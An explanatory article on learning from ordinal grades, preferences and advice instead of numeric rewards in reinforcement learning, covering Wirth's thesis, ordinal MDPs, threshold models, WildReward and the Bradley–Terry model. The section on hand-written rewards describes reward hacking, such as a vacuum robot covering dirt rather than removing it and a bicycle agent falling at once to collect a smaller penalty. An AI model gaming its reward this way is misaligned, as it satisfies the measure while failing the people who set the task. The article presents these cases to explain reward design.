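# Ordinal feedback, advice and preferences as alternatives to numeric reward

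## What can replace a numeric reward, and why would anyone want to replace it?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it sometimes receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the step or the outcome was. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a high total reward. The rules of a board game determine the reward, because a game ends in a win or a loss, but in most practical tasks a person has to invent the numbers.

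Researchers have therefore looked for feedback that is easier to supply. A teacher (a person, a program or another model) can rate an attempt on an ordered scale such as bad, fair, good. The teacher can also pick the better of two attempts or advise the agent what to do. Picking the better of two has become the standard method. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often take "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a common way of fine-tuning language models, to mean learning only from such comparisons.

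Wirth (2017) argues in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, that comparisons have two advantages over grades and advice. They are free of any scale, and they require no assumptions about the best outcome. How much these advantages matter depends first on what a numeric reward does well and where it fails.

### How reinforcement learning uses a number

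Suppose a small robot carries parcels across a town. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, its battery charge and what its camera shows. It chooses an *action*, such as turning or stopping, which leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run.

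Each step brings a reward. The total over a trajectory is the *return*, and where a task has no fixed end, later rewards count for less:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here τ is the trajectory, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

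*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) points out that this aim contains two simplifications. It reduces each trajectory to one number, and then reduces each policy, which may produce many different trajectories, to the average of those numbers. Suppose a policy delivers well nine times in ten and causes an accident the tenth time. Whether it beats leaving the robot in the depot depends on how large the numbers are, so knowing only that a delivery is better than an accident is not enough to decide.

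Wirth grants that a numeric signal contains a lot of information and that algorithms can maximise it efficiently. In some tasks, the number is already there to measure. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the time people wait for an elevator and the distance a robot covers while learning to walk.

### Where hand-written rewards go wrong

Elsewhere, the designer usually has some private sense of how good an outcome is, which the literature calls utility, and must translate it into explicit numbers. Wirth lists four ways this translation fails, and *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives nearly the same list.

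An agent may collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Both works use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through a camera. The robot can get the same reward by covering the dirt as by removing it.

A designer can guard against this by rewarding smaller subtasks, but then the reward both defines the goal and guides the agent towards it. Researchers call the guidance reward shaping, and the two purposes conflict. Wirth illustrates the conflict with a simulated bicycle that the agent has to keep upright for 500 steps. One reward function gives 1 for every step the bicycle stays up, which only defines the goal. Another subtracts a penalty for leaning, which guides the agent towards a stable, upright ride. Wirth trained the same learning system on each for 15 rounds. The learning curves differed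 greatly, and the leaning penalty seemed better suited to the task.

It also opened a loophole, because an agent that throws the bicycle over at once ends the run and receives only one step's penalty, which may be smaller than the total penalty for a long ride. Suppose the penalty is the square of the lean in radians, and the run ends when the lean passes 12 degrees, the limit in Wirth's version of the task. Riding for 500 steps at a steady lean of two degrees then gives a total penalty of about 0.61. The penalty during a fall is at most 0.044 a step, so any fall that takes 13 steps or fewer is penalised less than the ride. The specification in Wirth's appendix instead uses a reward of 1 minus the squared lean. The long ride then earns about 499 and the quick fall at most 13, so adding a constant to the reward at each step reverses the behaviour that a reward-maximising agent would learn.

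Some events ought to count as infinitely bad. Wirth and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where the agent should avoid a patient's death no matter what. But an infinite penalty breaks the algorithms, because any treatment with the slightest risk of death then has an average value of minus infinity, and the agent can't tell a small risk from a large one. The designer has to choose a finite figure, which was −60 for a death in the medical study that Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss. Wirth observes that any such figure fixes how many cured patients justify one death. Wirth treats this as part of a wider problem of arbitrary values. In a milder case, a recommender system may learn only whether a user opened the item it suggested, and the designer must still pick one number for yes and another for no.

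The last fault is that when a task has several objectives, a single numeric reward has to weight them against each other. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick, but it should also save its battery and keep its distance from pedestrians. Some algorithms compute the Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another, but someone must still choose one of them. Setting the weights beforehand does not help much, because the right trade-off is often unknown and is part of what the agent should learn.

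Published reward functions often have these faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. At least 13 mixed guidance into the reward, for instance by penalizing lane changes, which are sometimes the safe choice. For nine of the reward functions, the team could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total.

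The other two ranked the parked car first, but their penalties for collisions were very small. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before its total reward fell below that of staying parked. Under the most cautious reward function, it could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where road safety is not a goal. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

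The same complaint appears in papers published since that review. *RDA* (2026) calls manual reward design slow and brittle, and gives the example of a humanoid trained with a human-designed reward that reaches a box but does not complete the delivery. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists reward hacking, redundant terms and a mismatch with people's preferences as three recurring failures.

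A person no longer has to write the reward. In Eureka, a 2023 system that *RDA* describes, a language model proposes reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model refines the best of them. On standard locomotion and manipulation tasks, such methods match or surpass expert-designed rewards. This removes much of the labour, which weakens one reason for giving up numeric rewards. It does not show that the reward reflects what people want, so *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* uses people's comparisons to narrow down the weights in the reward.

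### What a teacher can give instead

Knox and colleagues remark that people find it difficult to score trips consistently but sometimes find it easy to judge one better than another. For example, people can rank a parked car above a crash without a formula.

Suppose the delivery robot has made four runs with the same parcel. In run A it reaches the right door on time. In run B it arrives late. In run C it gives up and returns to the depot, and in run D it knocks someone over. The teacher's utilities for these runs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 0 and D = −20. The agent never sees these numbers, and the teacher might be unable to write them down. The teacher could still respond in any of the following ways.

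| Kind of feedback | What the teacher might give |
|---|---|
| Numeric reward | A: 3, B: 2, C: 0, D: −20 |
| Grade | A: good, B: good, C: fair, D: bad |
| Preference | "A is better than B." "C is better than D." |
| Graded comparison | "A is slightly better than B." "C is much better than D." |
| Advice | "Slow down near pedestrians." "Take the wide street." |
| Demonstration | The teacher steers the robot through a delivery. |
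| Written criticism | "In run D you took the corner too fast to stop." |

The numeric row assumes that the translation has gone perfectly, which is just what the driving papers give reason to doubt.

A grade, or ordinal feedback, is a mark from an ordered scale with no stated distance between the marks. Chess commentators, for example, annotate moves with six symbols, from a double question mark for a blunder to a double exclamation mark for an excellent move, and use a separate scale for positions. Fürnkranz and colleagues stress that these symbols don't show what share of games a player will win. The position scale shows only that a position where White "has the upper hand" is preferable, for White, to one where White "is better".

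The two chess scales also show that it matters whether the teacher grades the move or the resulting position, since an excellent move may be the only escape from disaster and still lead to a poor position. In the robot example, the three-step scale hides the difference between A and B. The agent also cannot tell from it that the drop from fair to bad is 20 units of utility, while the drop from good to fair is 2 or 3.

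A preference, or comparison, is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better. Wirth connects it with psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement, which essentially treats such choices as reflecting an internal utility scale. The teacher may compare two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole trajectories. The choice affects how much the teacher must know, because ranking two actions requires foreseeing where each will lead, while ranking two finished trajectories only requires looking at how they turned out. A graded comparison adds a rough amount, such as "slightly" or "much" better.

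A teacher gives advice by telling the agent what to do or avoid, whether by recommending an action, stating a rule or making a correction. Advice applies to a situation rather than a finished run, so the teacher can give it before anything has gone wrong. Most of the advice-taking methods that Wirth and colleagues review keep a numeric reward and use advice only to speed up learning. An exception is a method by Faust and colleagues (2016), in which the teacher marks some states as attracting and others as repelling and supplies no other reward.

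A demonstration shows the agent a whole behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a demonstration counts as better than other runs only if they start from the same state, whereas a comparison can rank any two runs. Written criticism is free text about what was wrong with an attempt, sometimes with a suggested fix.

### Wirth's case for comparisons

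Wirth ranks the alternatives chiefly by what they demand of the teacher. To state a preference between trajectories, the teacher needs only the two runs. Someone who has seen C and D can put C first without knowing that a run as good as A is possible, so preferences require no assumptions about the optimum. They are also scale-free because the teacher never has to place a run on a scale. Doubling every utility, or adding five to each, would leave every comparison unchanged.

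Grades require somewhat more from the teacher, who needs a coarse scale and so some idea of where "fair" ends and "good" begins. Advice requires even more, because to recommend the wide street, the teacher must expect it to turn out better than every other route. Wirth holds that this takes domain knowledge and usually a rough notion of the optimal policy. Demonstrations are similar, because most methods that learn from them assume that the teacher's behaviour is optimal or close to it.

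On this account, comparisons are the least demanding kind of feedback and the most general, since the other kinds can be converted into them. The robot's four grades yield five of the six possible comparisons, all except A against B. Comparisons can't be converted back, because however many pairs the teacher ranks, the answers won't show which runs the teacher would call good. Wirth therefore concedes that preferences may contain less information than other feedback, but doubts that people can reliably convey the extra information in a ranking.

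Comparing two long trajectories is easier for the teacher but leaves more work for the agent. The comparison does not identify which decisions made one trajectory better, so the agent has to infer them, a problem known as credit assignment. Comparing single actions would nearly eliminate this problem, but the teacher would again have to predict the consequences of each action. Wirth's claim is therefore strongest for trajectories, where the agent's computation is hardest.

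The claim that preferences demand the least of the teacher is an argument that needs testing, and Wirth hedges it with "arguably." The survey, whose final revision came some months after the thesis, repeats that grades convert into comparisons, but its matching passage omits the statement that grades and advice demand more of the teacher. Both works also cite experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) in which a mixture of comparisons and numeric scores gave better performance, which suggests that comparisons are not all an agent needs. More recent work often treats the kinds of feedback as complementary. For example, *MAVRL* (2026) learns reward functions from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, separately and together.

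The ranking by effort is the least supported part. Wirth derives it from what a teacher would have to know, and does not measure how long people take or how often they make mistakes with each kind of feedback. The thesis has a chapter on human judgements in annotated chess games, but the commentators gave grades, and Wirth computed the comparisons from them. Those data can show that an agent learns from comparisons, but not that people find comparing easier than grading.

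## How does an agent learn from grades that have an order but no distances?

Wirth objects to grades because the teacher needs a scale to give them. Grades are also a problem for the agent, because it has to average its rewards and a grade such as "fair" has no numeric value.

The obvious remedy is to number the grades and carry on as before. Suppose the delivery robot can follow either of two policies. The hasty policy takes narrow streets. Out of ten runs, eight earn a "good" and two, in which the robot knocks someone over, earn a "bad". The cautious policy sends the robot back to the depot whenever the streets are busy, and earns a "fair" every time. Here are two numberings that both respect the order of the grades:

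| Bad | Fair | Good | Average of hasty policy | Average of cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The first numbering favours the hasty policy and the second favours the cautious one, but the agent can't work out from the grades which numbering to use. The teacher's hidden utilities are at most 3 for a good run, 0 for a return to the depot and −20 for an accident. The hasty policy averages −1.6 at best under these utilities, so an agent trained on 0, 1 and 2 would learn the wrong policy.

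The same reversal occurs in tasks that unfold over time. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) describes an agent that can choose a small reward or a big one at each step. Half the time, the big reward leads to a state where the agent earns nothing for a step. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, choosing the big reward is worth 3.2 and choosing the small one is worth 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, choosing the big reward is worth 16 and choosing the small one is worth 18.

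In a 2012 sequel, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng works out how much of the numbering is arbitrary. Except in tasks where runs can end early, as with the bicycle, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive one leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the designer can set the lowest grade to 0 and the highest to 1. This settles both values when there are only two grades, but with three the designer must still choose a value for "fair", and the hasty policy ranks higher whenever that value is below 0.8.

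### Comparing policies by the grades they earn

Weng proposed starting from the order alone. Weng's version of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, gives each step a grade instead of a number. The value of a policy is then a list of how often it can expect to earn each grade, with later steps discounted. Dividing each entry by the total turns the list into shares. If each robot run counts as one step, the hasty policy's shares are 20 per cent bad and 80 per cent good.

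The shares are sometimes enough to rank two policies. If, for every grade, one policy earns that grade or better at least as often as the other, it does at least as well under every numbering. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. But the hasty policy earns "good" more often and the cautious policy earns "fair or better" more often, so neither dominates. Weng expects this to happen with too many policies for dominance to be much use by itself.

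An agent can also compare two policies by drawing one grade from each and preferring the policy more likely to get the better grade, but these preferences can form a cycle. Weng adapts an example with five grades. The first policy earns the second-best grade 51 per cent of the time and the worst grade otherwise. The second always earns the middle grade. The third earns the best grade 49 per cent of the time and the second-worst otherwise. The first policy beats the second in 51 per cent of draws, the second beats the third in 51 per cent, and the third beats the first in about 74 per cent.

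Weng avoids the circularity by comparing every policy with one fixed benchmark, called a reference point. For a robot crossing dangerous ground, with steps graded from "safe" to "very dangerous", the benchmark could be a path people already find acceptable or a policy already in use. A policy's score is the chance that a grade drawn from it matches or beats a grade drawn from the benchmark.

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy, which serves as the benchmark, earns "bad" 10 per cent of the time, "fair" 40 per cent and "good" 50 per cent. A "bad" then matches or beats 10 per cent of the benchmark's grades, a "fair" 50 per cent and a "good" all of them. The hasty policy scores 0.82 and the cautious one 0.5. If the current policy instead earns "bad" 10 per cent of the time, "fair" 80 per cent and "good" 10 per cent, a "fair" matches or beats 90 per cent of the benchmark's grades. The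 cautious policy then scores 0.9, higher than the hasty policy's 0.82.

The benchmark in effect supplies the missing numbers, and such numbers are hard to avoid. Weng proves that any ranking by grade counts is identical to the ranking produced by some numeric reward if it meets three conditions: it covers all policies without cycles, it ignores whatever two policies have in common, and it lets any advantage outweigh any disadvantage if the advantage is repeated often enough. The third condition rules out treating an event, such as the patient's death in the cancer example, as infinitely bad.

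The reference point helps justify the numbers, because a designer can defend "at least as good as what we do now" more easily than "fair is worth 0.7". It also shows that the ordinary practice of numbering grades in equal steps amounts to choosing a benchmark in which every grade is equally common. Still, Weng concedes that the method only moves the difficulty from setting the numbers to picking the benchmark.

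The 2012 paper therefore offers a second method, which compares policies by their median grade or another quantile and doesn't require numbering the grades. The hasty policy wins on the median, which is "good". A more careful designer could compare the grade that each policy reaches at least 95 per cent of the time, which is "bad" for the hasty policy and "fair" for the cautious one.

But a median reflects only the middle outcome, so the hasty policy could cause accidents in 49 per cent of its runs and still have a median of "good". The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. With numeric rewards, some policy is best from every state, but the route with the better median from a crossroads can have the worse median from the depot, because the depot's median includes runs that never reach the crossroads. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert,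 Weng and Xu, 2016) gives a later algorithm for this criterion and tests it on random problems and on the control of a data centre.

The agent can also ask for the missing information. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) have a tutor compare sequences of rewards whenever the known order isn't enough to make a choice. They prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

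### Deep ordinal reinforcement learning

Weng's two papers assume that the agent already knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that learned from grades by trial and error. They started from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps, for each action in each state, a running estimate of the total reward to come. They replaced that estimate with a list D(s, a) that had one entry per grade. After every step the agent updated the list:

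D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α[e + γD(s′, a*) − D(s, a)]

Here e is a list with a 1 for the grade just received and 0 elsewhere, s′ is the next state, a* is the action that looks best in s′, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how fast the agent learns. In the deep version, a separate neural network for each action predicted the list, so the agent could also handle states it had never visited.

To choose an action, the agent turned the lists into probabilities and computed the chance that each action would earn a better grade than another, with a tie counting as half a win:

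P(a beats b) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) × [p₁(b) + … + pᵢ₋₁(b) + ½pᵢ(b)]

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that action a earns grade i. It then averaged this chance over all the other available actions, which thus served as the benchmark. If the narrow street earns 80 per cent good and 20 per cent bad, and the wide street always earns fair, the narrow street wins by 0.8 to 0.2. The result is the same whether "bad" means a scratched parcel or an injured pedestrian.

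The benchmark also changes with the available actions. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), which uses the same kind of score, notes that each action's score depends on the grades of all the others. Suppose the narrow street earns good 55 per cent of the time and bad 45 per cent. It beats the wide street by 0.55 to 0.45. If a third street that always earns bad is added, the wide street's score rises to 0.725 and the narrow street's to only about 0.66. The robot then switches to the wide street, even though it would never take the third.

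Zap and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. They used the ranks of the tasks' built-in rewards as grades, without a teacher. For comparison, they trained ordinary agents on the original rewards and on the same rewards after subtracting the lowest one and dividing by 100.

With simple Q-learning, the ordinal agent learned to balance the pole faster than the ordinary agent did with the original rewards. It learned the pendulum task more slowly at first, but after 10,000 training runs both agents succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. With neural networks and 1,000 runs, the ordinal agent and the ordinary agent with the original rewards both solved the pendulum task almost every time. With the altered rewards, the ordinary agent solved it only 60 per cent of the time. The ordinal agent needed about twice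 as much computing time as the ordinary agent on that task.

The experiments showed that an agent could learn these tasks from the order of the grades alone. They were a weaker test of whether grades protect against badly chosen numbers, because subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 keeps the relative distances between rewards the same, while the robot's two numberings differ in those distances.

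### A hidden score with thresholds

Most later work brings the numbers back but learns them from the grades. The method is ordinal regression, which statisticians have used since at least 1980. It assumes that every run x has a hidden score s(x) and that thresholds cut the range of scores into grades. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the standard formula for the probability that the grade z is k or lower:

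P(z ≤ k | x) = σ(ζₖ − s(x)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

ζₖ is the threshold between grade k and the next one up. The probability of getting exactly grade k is the difference between two neighbouring values.

Suppose the threshold between bad and fair is −1, the threshold between fair and good is 2, and a run has a score of 1. The chance of "bad" is σ(−2), or about 0.12. The chance of "fair or worse" is σ(1), or about 0.73. That leaves about 0.61 for "fair" and 0.27 for "good". If the teacher says "good", training raises the run's score and lowers the upper threshold a little, so "good" becomes more likely. Over many grades the scores and thresholds settle, and the score can then serve as an ordinary numeric reward.

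The model infers the distances from the teacher's inconsistency. If runs that sometimes earn "bad" hardly ever earn "good", the model makes the interval for "fair" wide. If similar runs earn all three grades, it makes the interval narrow. This inference depends on the assumed shape of the noise, here the logistic curve σ. It also fails when the model can place every training example in the right interval. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, once it does, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 improves the fit, so they grow without limit. To prevent this, they penalize large thresholds.

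*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) places the boundaries differently, so that the model gives each grade as often as the teacher did. In the paper's simulations, more grades did not always help. A walking robot learned better with five or six grades than with fewer, but a four-legged one did best with two or three.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this earlier method pulls every run towards the middle of its grade, which would erase the difference between an on-time delivery and a late one if both earned "good". Their method has no boundaries between grades. It draws one run from each grade, ranks the runs by predicted return, and penalises the squared gap between rank and grade. They prove that if the teacher never misgrades a run, the teacher's true reward function is among the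 best solutions. The threshold model doesn't need this assumption because it allows for grading errors.

### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

Chatbot users usually see one answer at a time and react to it, so grading an answer is more natural for them than comparing two. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

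In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. The team had a language model sort a larger set of messages into five levels of satisfaction and dropped the neutral ones, which left 186,000 examples with four grades: rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

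Some of these grades came from the labelling model or the team rather than from users. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions let the labelling model assess the answer directly and label a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. In another 572 cases, the team overrode users who had complained about a justified refusal. User satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to what the designer wants when a user asks for something harmful. Without that correction, the smaller of the team's two models chose the proper refusal in 28.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 90.4 per cent with it.

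For each of the three boundaries between grades, the reward model predicts the probability that the user's satisfaction lies above it. The final score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Peng and colleagues choose ordinal regression partly because it does not assume equal intervals between grades. That is true of the training, but the final score does assume equal intervals, because it is the expected grade with the grades numbered 1 to 4.

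The team compared the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight existing reward models, typically trained on large collections of preferences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including the best score among the eight on each test.

| Test | WildReward | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
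| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on the two tests that favour factual accuracy over length and style, and trails on the other five. This is a good result for a model trained without human-labelled comparisons, since some of the competing models have 70 billion parameters.

Grades should have a clearer advantage when scores have to be comparable across conversations, because comparing two answers to one question gives little information about whether either is good. On 948 held-out reactions, WildReward was much better than the other models at giving higher scores to answers that users liked than to answers that other users disliked. The test favoured WildReward, since the reactions came from the same collection and labelling process as its training data.

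Peng and colleagues also used the model to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with ArmoRM, one of the eight rivals, raised it to 60.4. At each step the chatbot generated eight answers and was trained to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one, so the size of the gap between their scores did not matter. The numbering of the grades could still matter because it can change which answer ranks first, as it did with the robot's two policies.

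### Thresholds for graded comparisons

The same method works for graded comparisons, but the hidden quantity is the difference between two scores. With thresholds at 0.5 and 5, for instance, a difference of 1 makes the robot's on-time run "slightly better" than the late one, and a difference of 20 makes giving up "much better" than an accident. If the only grades are "better" and "worse", separated by a threshold at zero, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of plain comparisons.

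Before this, developers mostly set the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three such methods. For Llama 2, Meta required a gap of 3, 2, 1 or 0 between the scores, depending on how strong the preference was. A second method gives strong preferences two or three times the weight of slight ones. A third treats "significantly better" as a 95 per cent chance of being preferred, and weaker grades as 85, 75 and 65 per cent.

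To test learned thresholds against these, the team trained reward models from three language models on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which annotators compare answers on a seven-step scale. They scored the models on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, giving twelve settings in all. The main threshold method, which treats "slightly better" and "slightly worse" as mirror images, had the best average in seven settings, a hand-set method in four, and another threshold method in one. Some wins were clear, such as 84.3 per cent against 80.2 for the best hand-set method in one setting, but in another the hand-set method won by 80.0 to 77.9. The team used one fixed random seed throughout, so the smallest differences may be chance.

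The thresholds help more with predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out comparisons, the model predicted the exact step 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one step 72.5 per cent of the time. When the team fitted thresholds to the hand-set models after training, the best results were 16.1 and 48.7 per cent.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, and that the average score gap on the pairs it got wrong was 87 per cent smaller. The error count is more informative, because the team's own experiments show that the penalty on large thresholds also holds down the scores. We should therefore expect smaller gaps whether or not the model is better calibrated.

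### One scale for every teacher

All these models fit one set of boundaries to everyone's grades. Suppose a strict teacher calls a run good only if its utility is above 2.5, and a lenient teacher calls it good if its utility is above 1. The strict teacher grades the robot's late delivery, with a utility of 2, as fair. The lenient teacher grades a worse run, with a utility of 1.5, as good. A model trained on both grades learns to rank the worse run higher, although either teacher alone would have ranked the pair correctly. Wirth's point about scales is strong here, because the fault appears even when both teachers grade carefully and agree about what they want.

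White and colleagues recognise that people give grades in different proportions, and they set the boundaries between grades to match those proportions. Fitting the boundaries separately for each teacher would correct for strictness only if the teachers saw similar runs, because even a lenient teacher would give mostly bad grades after seeing mostly accidents. Kharyal and colleagues cite evidence that people also change their standards over time, and their method lets grades split and merge during training. They found large differences between the participants in their user study.

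WildReward's input contains the conversation but nothing that identifies the user, so it can't separate a user's strictness from the quality of the answer. Peng and colleagues found that, for the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better model. Having more users may average out some of the differences in strictness, but the finding doesn't show that users share a scale.

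To simulate annotators who consistently apply the wrong thresholds, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down. Their model lost almost no accuracy, even when they moved every label. But they chose the direction at random for each label, whereas a strict annotator errs in the same direction every time, so the test doesn't show whether the model can handle annotators who use different scales.

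*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) ties each grade to the share of people who would prefer the first answer, so "slightly better" might mean 60 per cent. This gives annotators a common unit, but it requires their grades to match those shares on average. Asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer would also give them a common unit.

Differences in how annotators use a scale distort graded comparisons less than grades of single runs. If one annotator says "much better" where another says "slightly better", the model's estimate of the size of the difference will be off, but the annotators still agree on which answer is better.

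## How does an agent learn from comparisons?

Comparing two runs avoids the problem of strict and lenient teachers scoring the same run differently, but it gives the agent less information than numeric scores would. "Run A is better than run B" contains no number to average and doesn't show how either run compares with a third.

### A decision process without rewards

Wirth and colleagues take a Markov decision process and replace its reward function with ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the teacher prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. The states, the actions and the chances of moving between states stay the same. The preference is probabilistic because teachers make mistakes and may answer the same question differently on different days. The agent doesn't know ρ and sees only a list of the teacher's answers.

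The agent's aim is to make the preferred trajectories likely and the others unlikely. It can't simply pick a trajectory, because chance also affects what happens:

Pr(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here μ is the chance of starting in a state, and δ is the chance of moving from one state to the next. The agent controls only the π terms, which are its policy.

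Merely making run A more probable than run B is too weak a goal, because a tiny difference would satisfy it. Some of the teacher's answers may also contradict each other. Learning methods therefore calculate a loss for each answer, which measures how badly the agent's current behaviour or predictions fit it, and minimise the total. A designer could give answers about accidents more weight than answers about lateness, but Wirth and colleagues found that every method available in 2017 weighted all answers equally.

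An agent can learn a policy from a teacher's comparisons in three ways. It can fit the policy directly, fit a model that predicts which option the teacher would prefer, or fit a utility function and then maximise it as if it were a reward.

One early direct method keeps a pool of candidate policies. The teacher compares runs from different candidates, and the method creates new candidates from those that win most often. This requires no hidden utility, but answers about one pair of policies don't help compare the next pair, so the teacher has to keep answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers hardly used direct methods for a long time and that fitting a utility function became the dominant approach.

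### Predicting which action wins

Fürnkranz and colleagues took the second route with a method called preference-based policy iteration. Suppose the delivery robot is at a crossroads and can take the narrow street, take the wide street or turn back. The method starts from a random policy and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a sample of states, such as this crossroads. For each available action, it simulates several runs that begin with that action and then follow the current policy.
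2. It compares the runs. If those that begin with the wide street are clearly better than those that begin with the narrow one, it records that the wide street beats the narrow street in this state.
3. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions to predict the winner from the state. Three actions need three classifiers, and 17 actions need 136.
4. In any state, the classifiers vote, and the action with the most votes becomes the new policy's choice.

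The method has to repeat the steps because the value of the first action depends on what the robot does afterwards. The wide street may look bad as long as the policy still crashes at the far end.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the preference method on balancing a pole and on driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They compared it with an older method that ran the same simulations but learned only from states where one action clearly beat all the others. With nine actions to choose from, the older method could use 27 per cent of the sampled states in the pole task and 15 per cent in the car task. The preference method could use 78 and 54 per cent, because it could learn from any state where one action clearly beat another. As the number of actions rose from three to 17, the older method's best success rate fell while the preference method's stayed about the same.

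The comparisons in these tests came from the tasks' numeric rewards, not from people, so the results show only the benefit of learning from every pair of actions.

The second route can also handle pairs that the teacher can't rank. In their simulation of cancer treatment, Fürnkranz and colleagues counted one course of treatment as better if the patient survived it and not the other. If the patient survived both, a course counted as better only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the method recorded no preference and trained on fewer pairs. A single utility scale can't leave a pair unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

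The drawback is that the method needs many comparisons. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey* that each preference updates only one pair of actions in one state. The method also needs a simulator that can return the robot to the same crossroads many times.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A utility function makes each answer go further, because the agent can use it to score runs that the teacher has never seen. Fitting one requires a rule that connects utilities to answers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each run a strength of e^U, where U is the run's utility, and assumes that the chance of choosing a run is its share of the combined strength:

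P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = e^U(τ₁) / (e^U(τ₁) + e^U(τ₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^U(τ₁) gives

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂))) = σ(U(τ₁) − U(τ₂))

where σ is the same logistic curve as in the threshold model for grades. Only the difference in utility matters.

If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product of the individual probabilities. The best-fitting utilities make this product as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and to minimise its negative:

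Loss = −Σ ln σ(U(winner) − U(loser))

With the robot's utilities of A = 3, B = 2, C = 0 and D = −20, the model gives these values:

| Teacher's answer | Difference in utility | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C over D | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |
| B over A | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| D over C | −20 | 0.000000002 | 20 |

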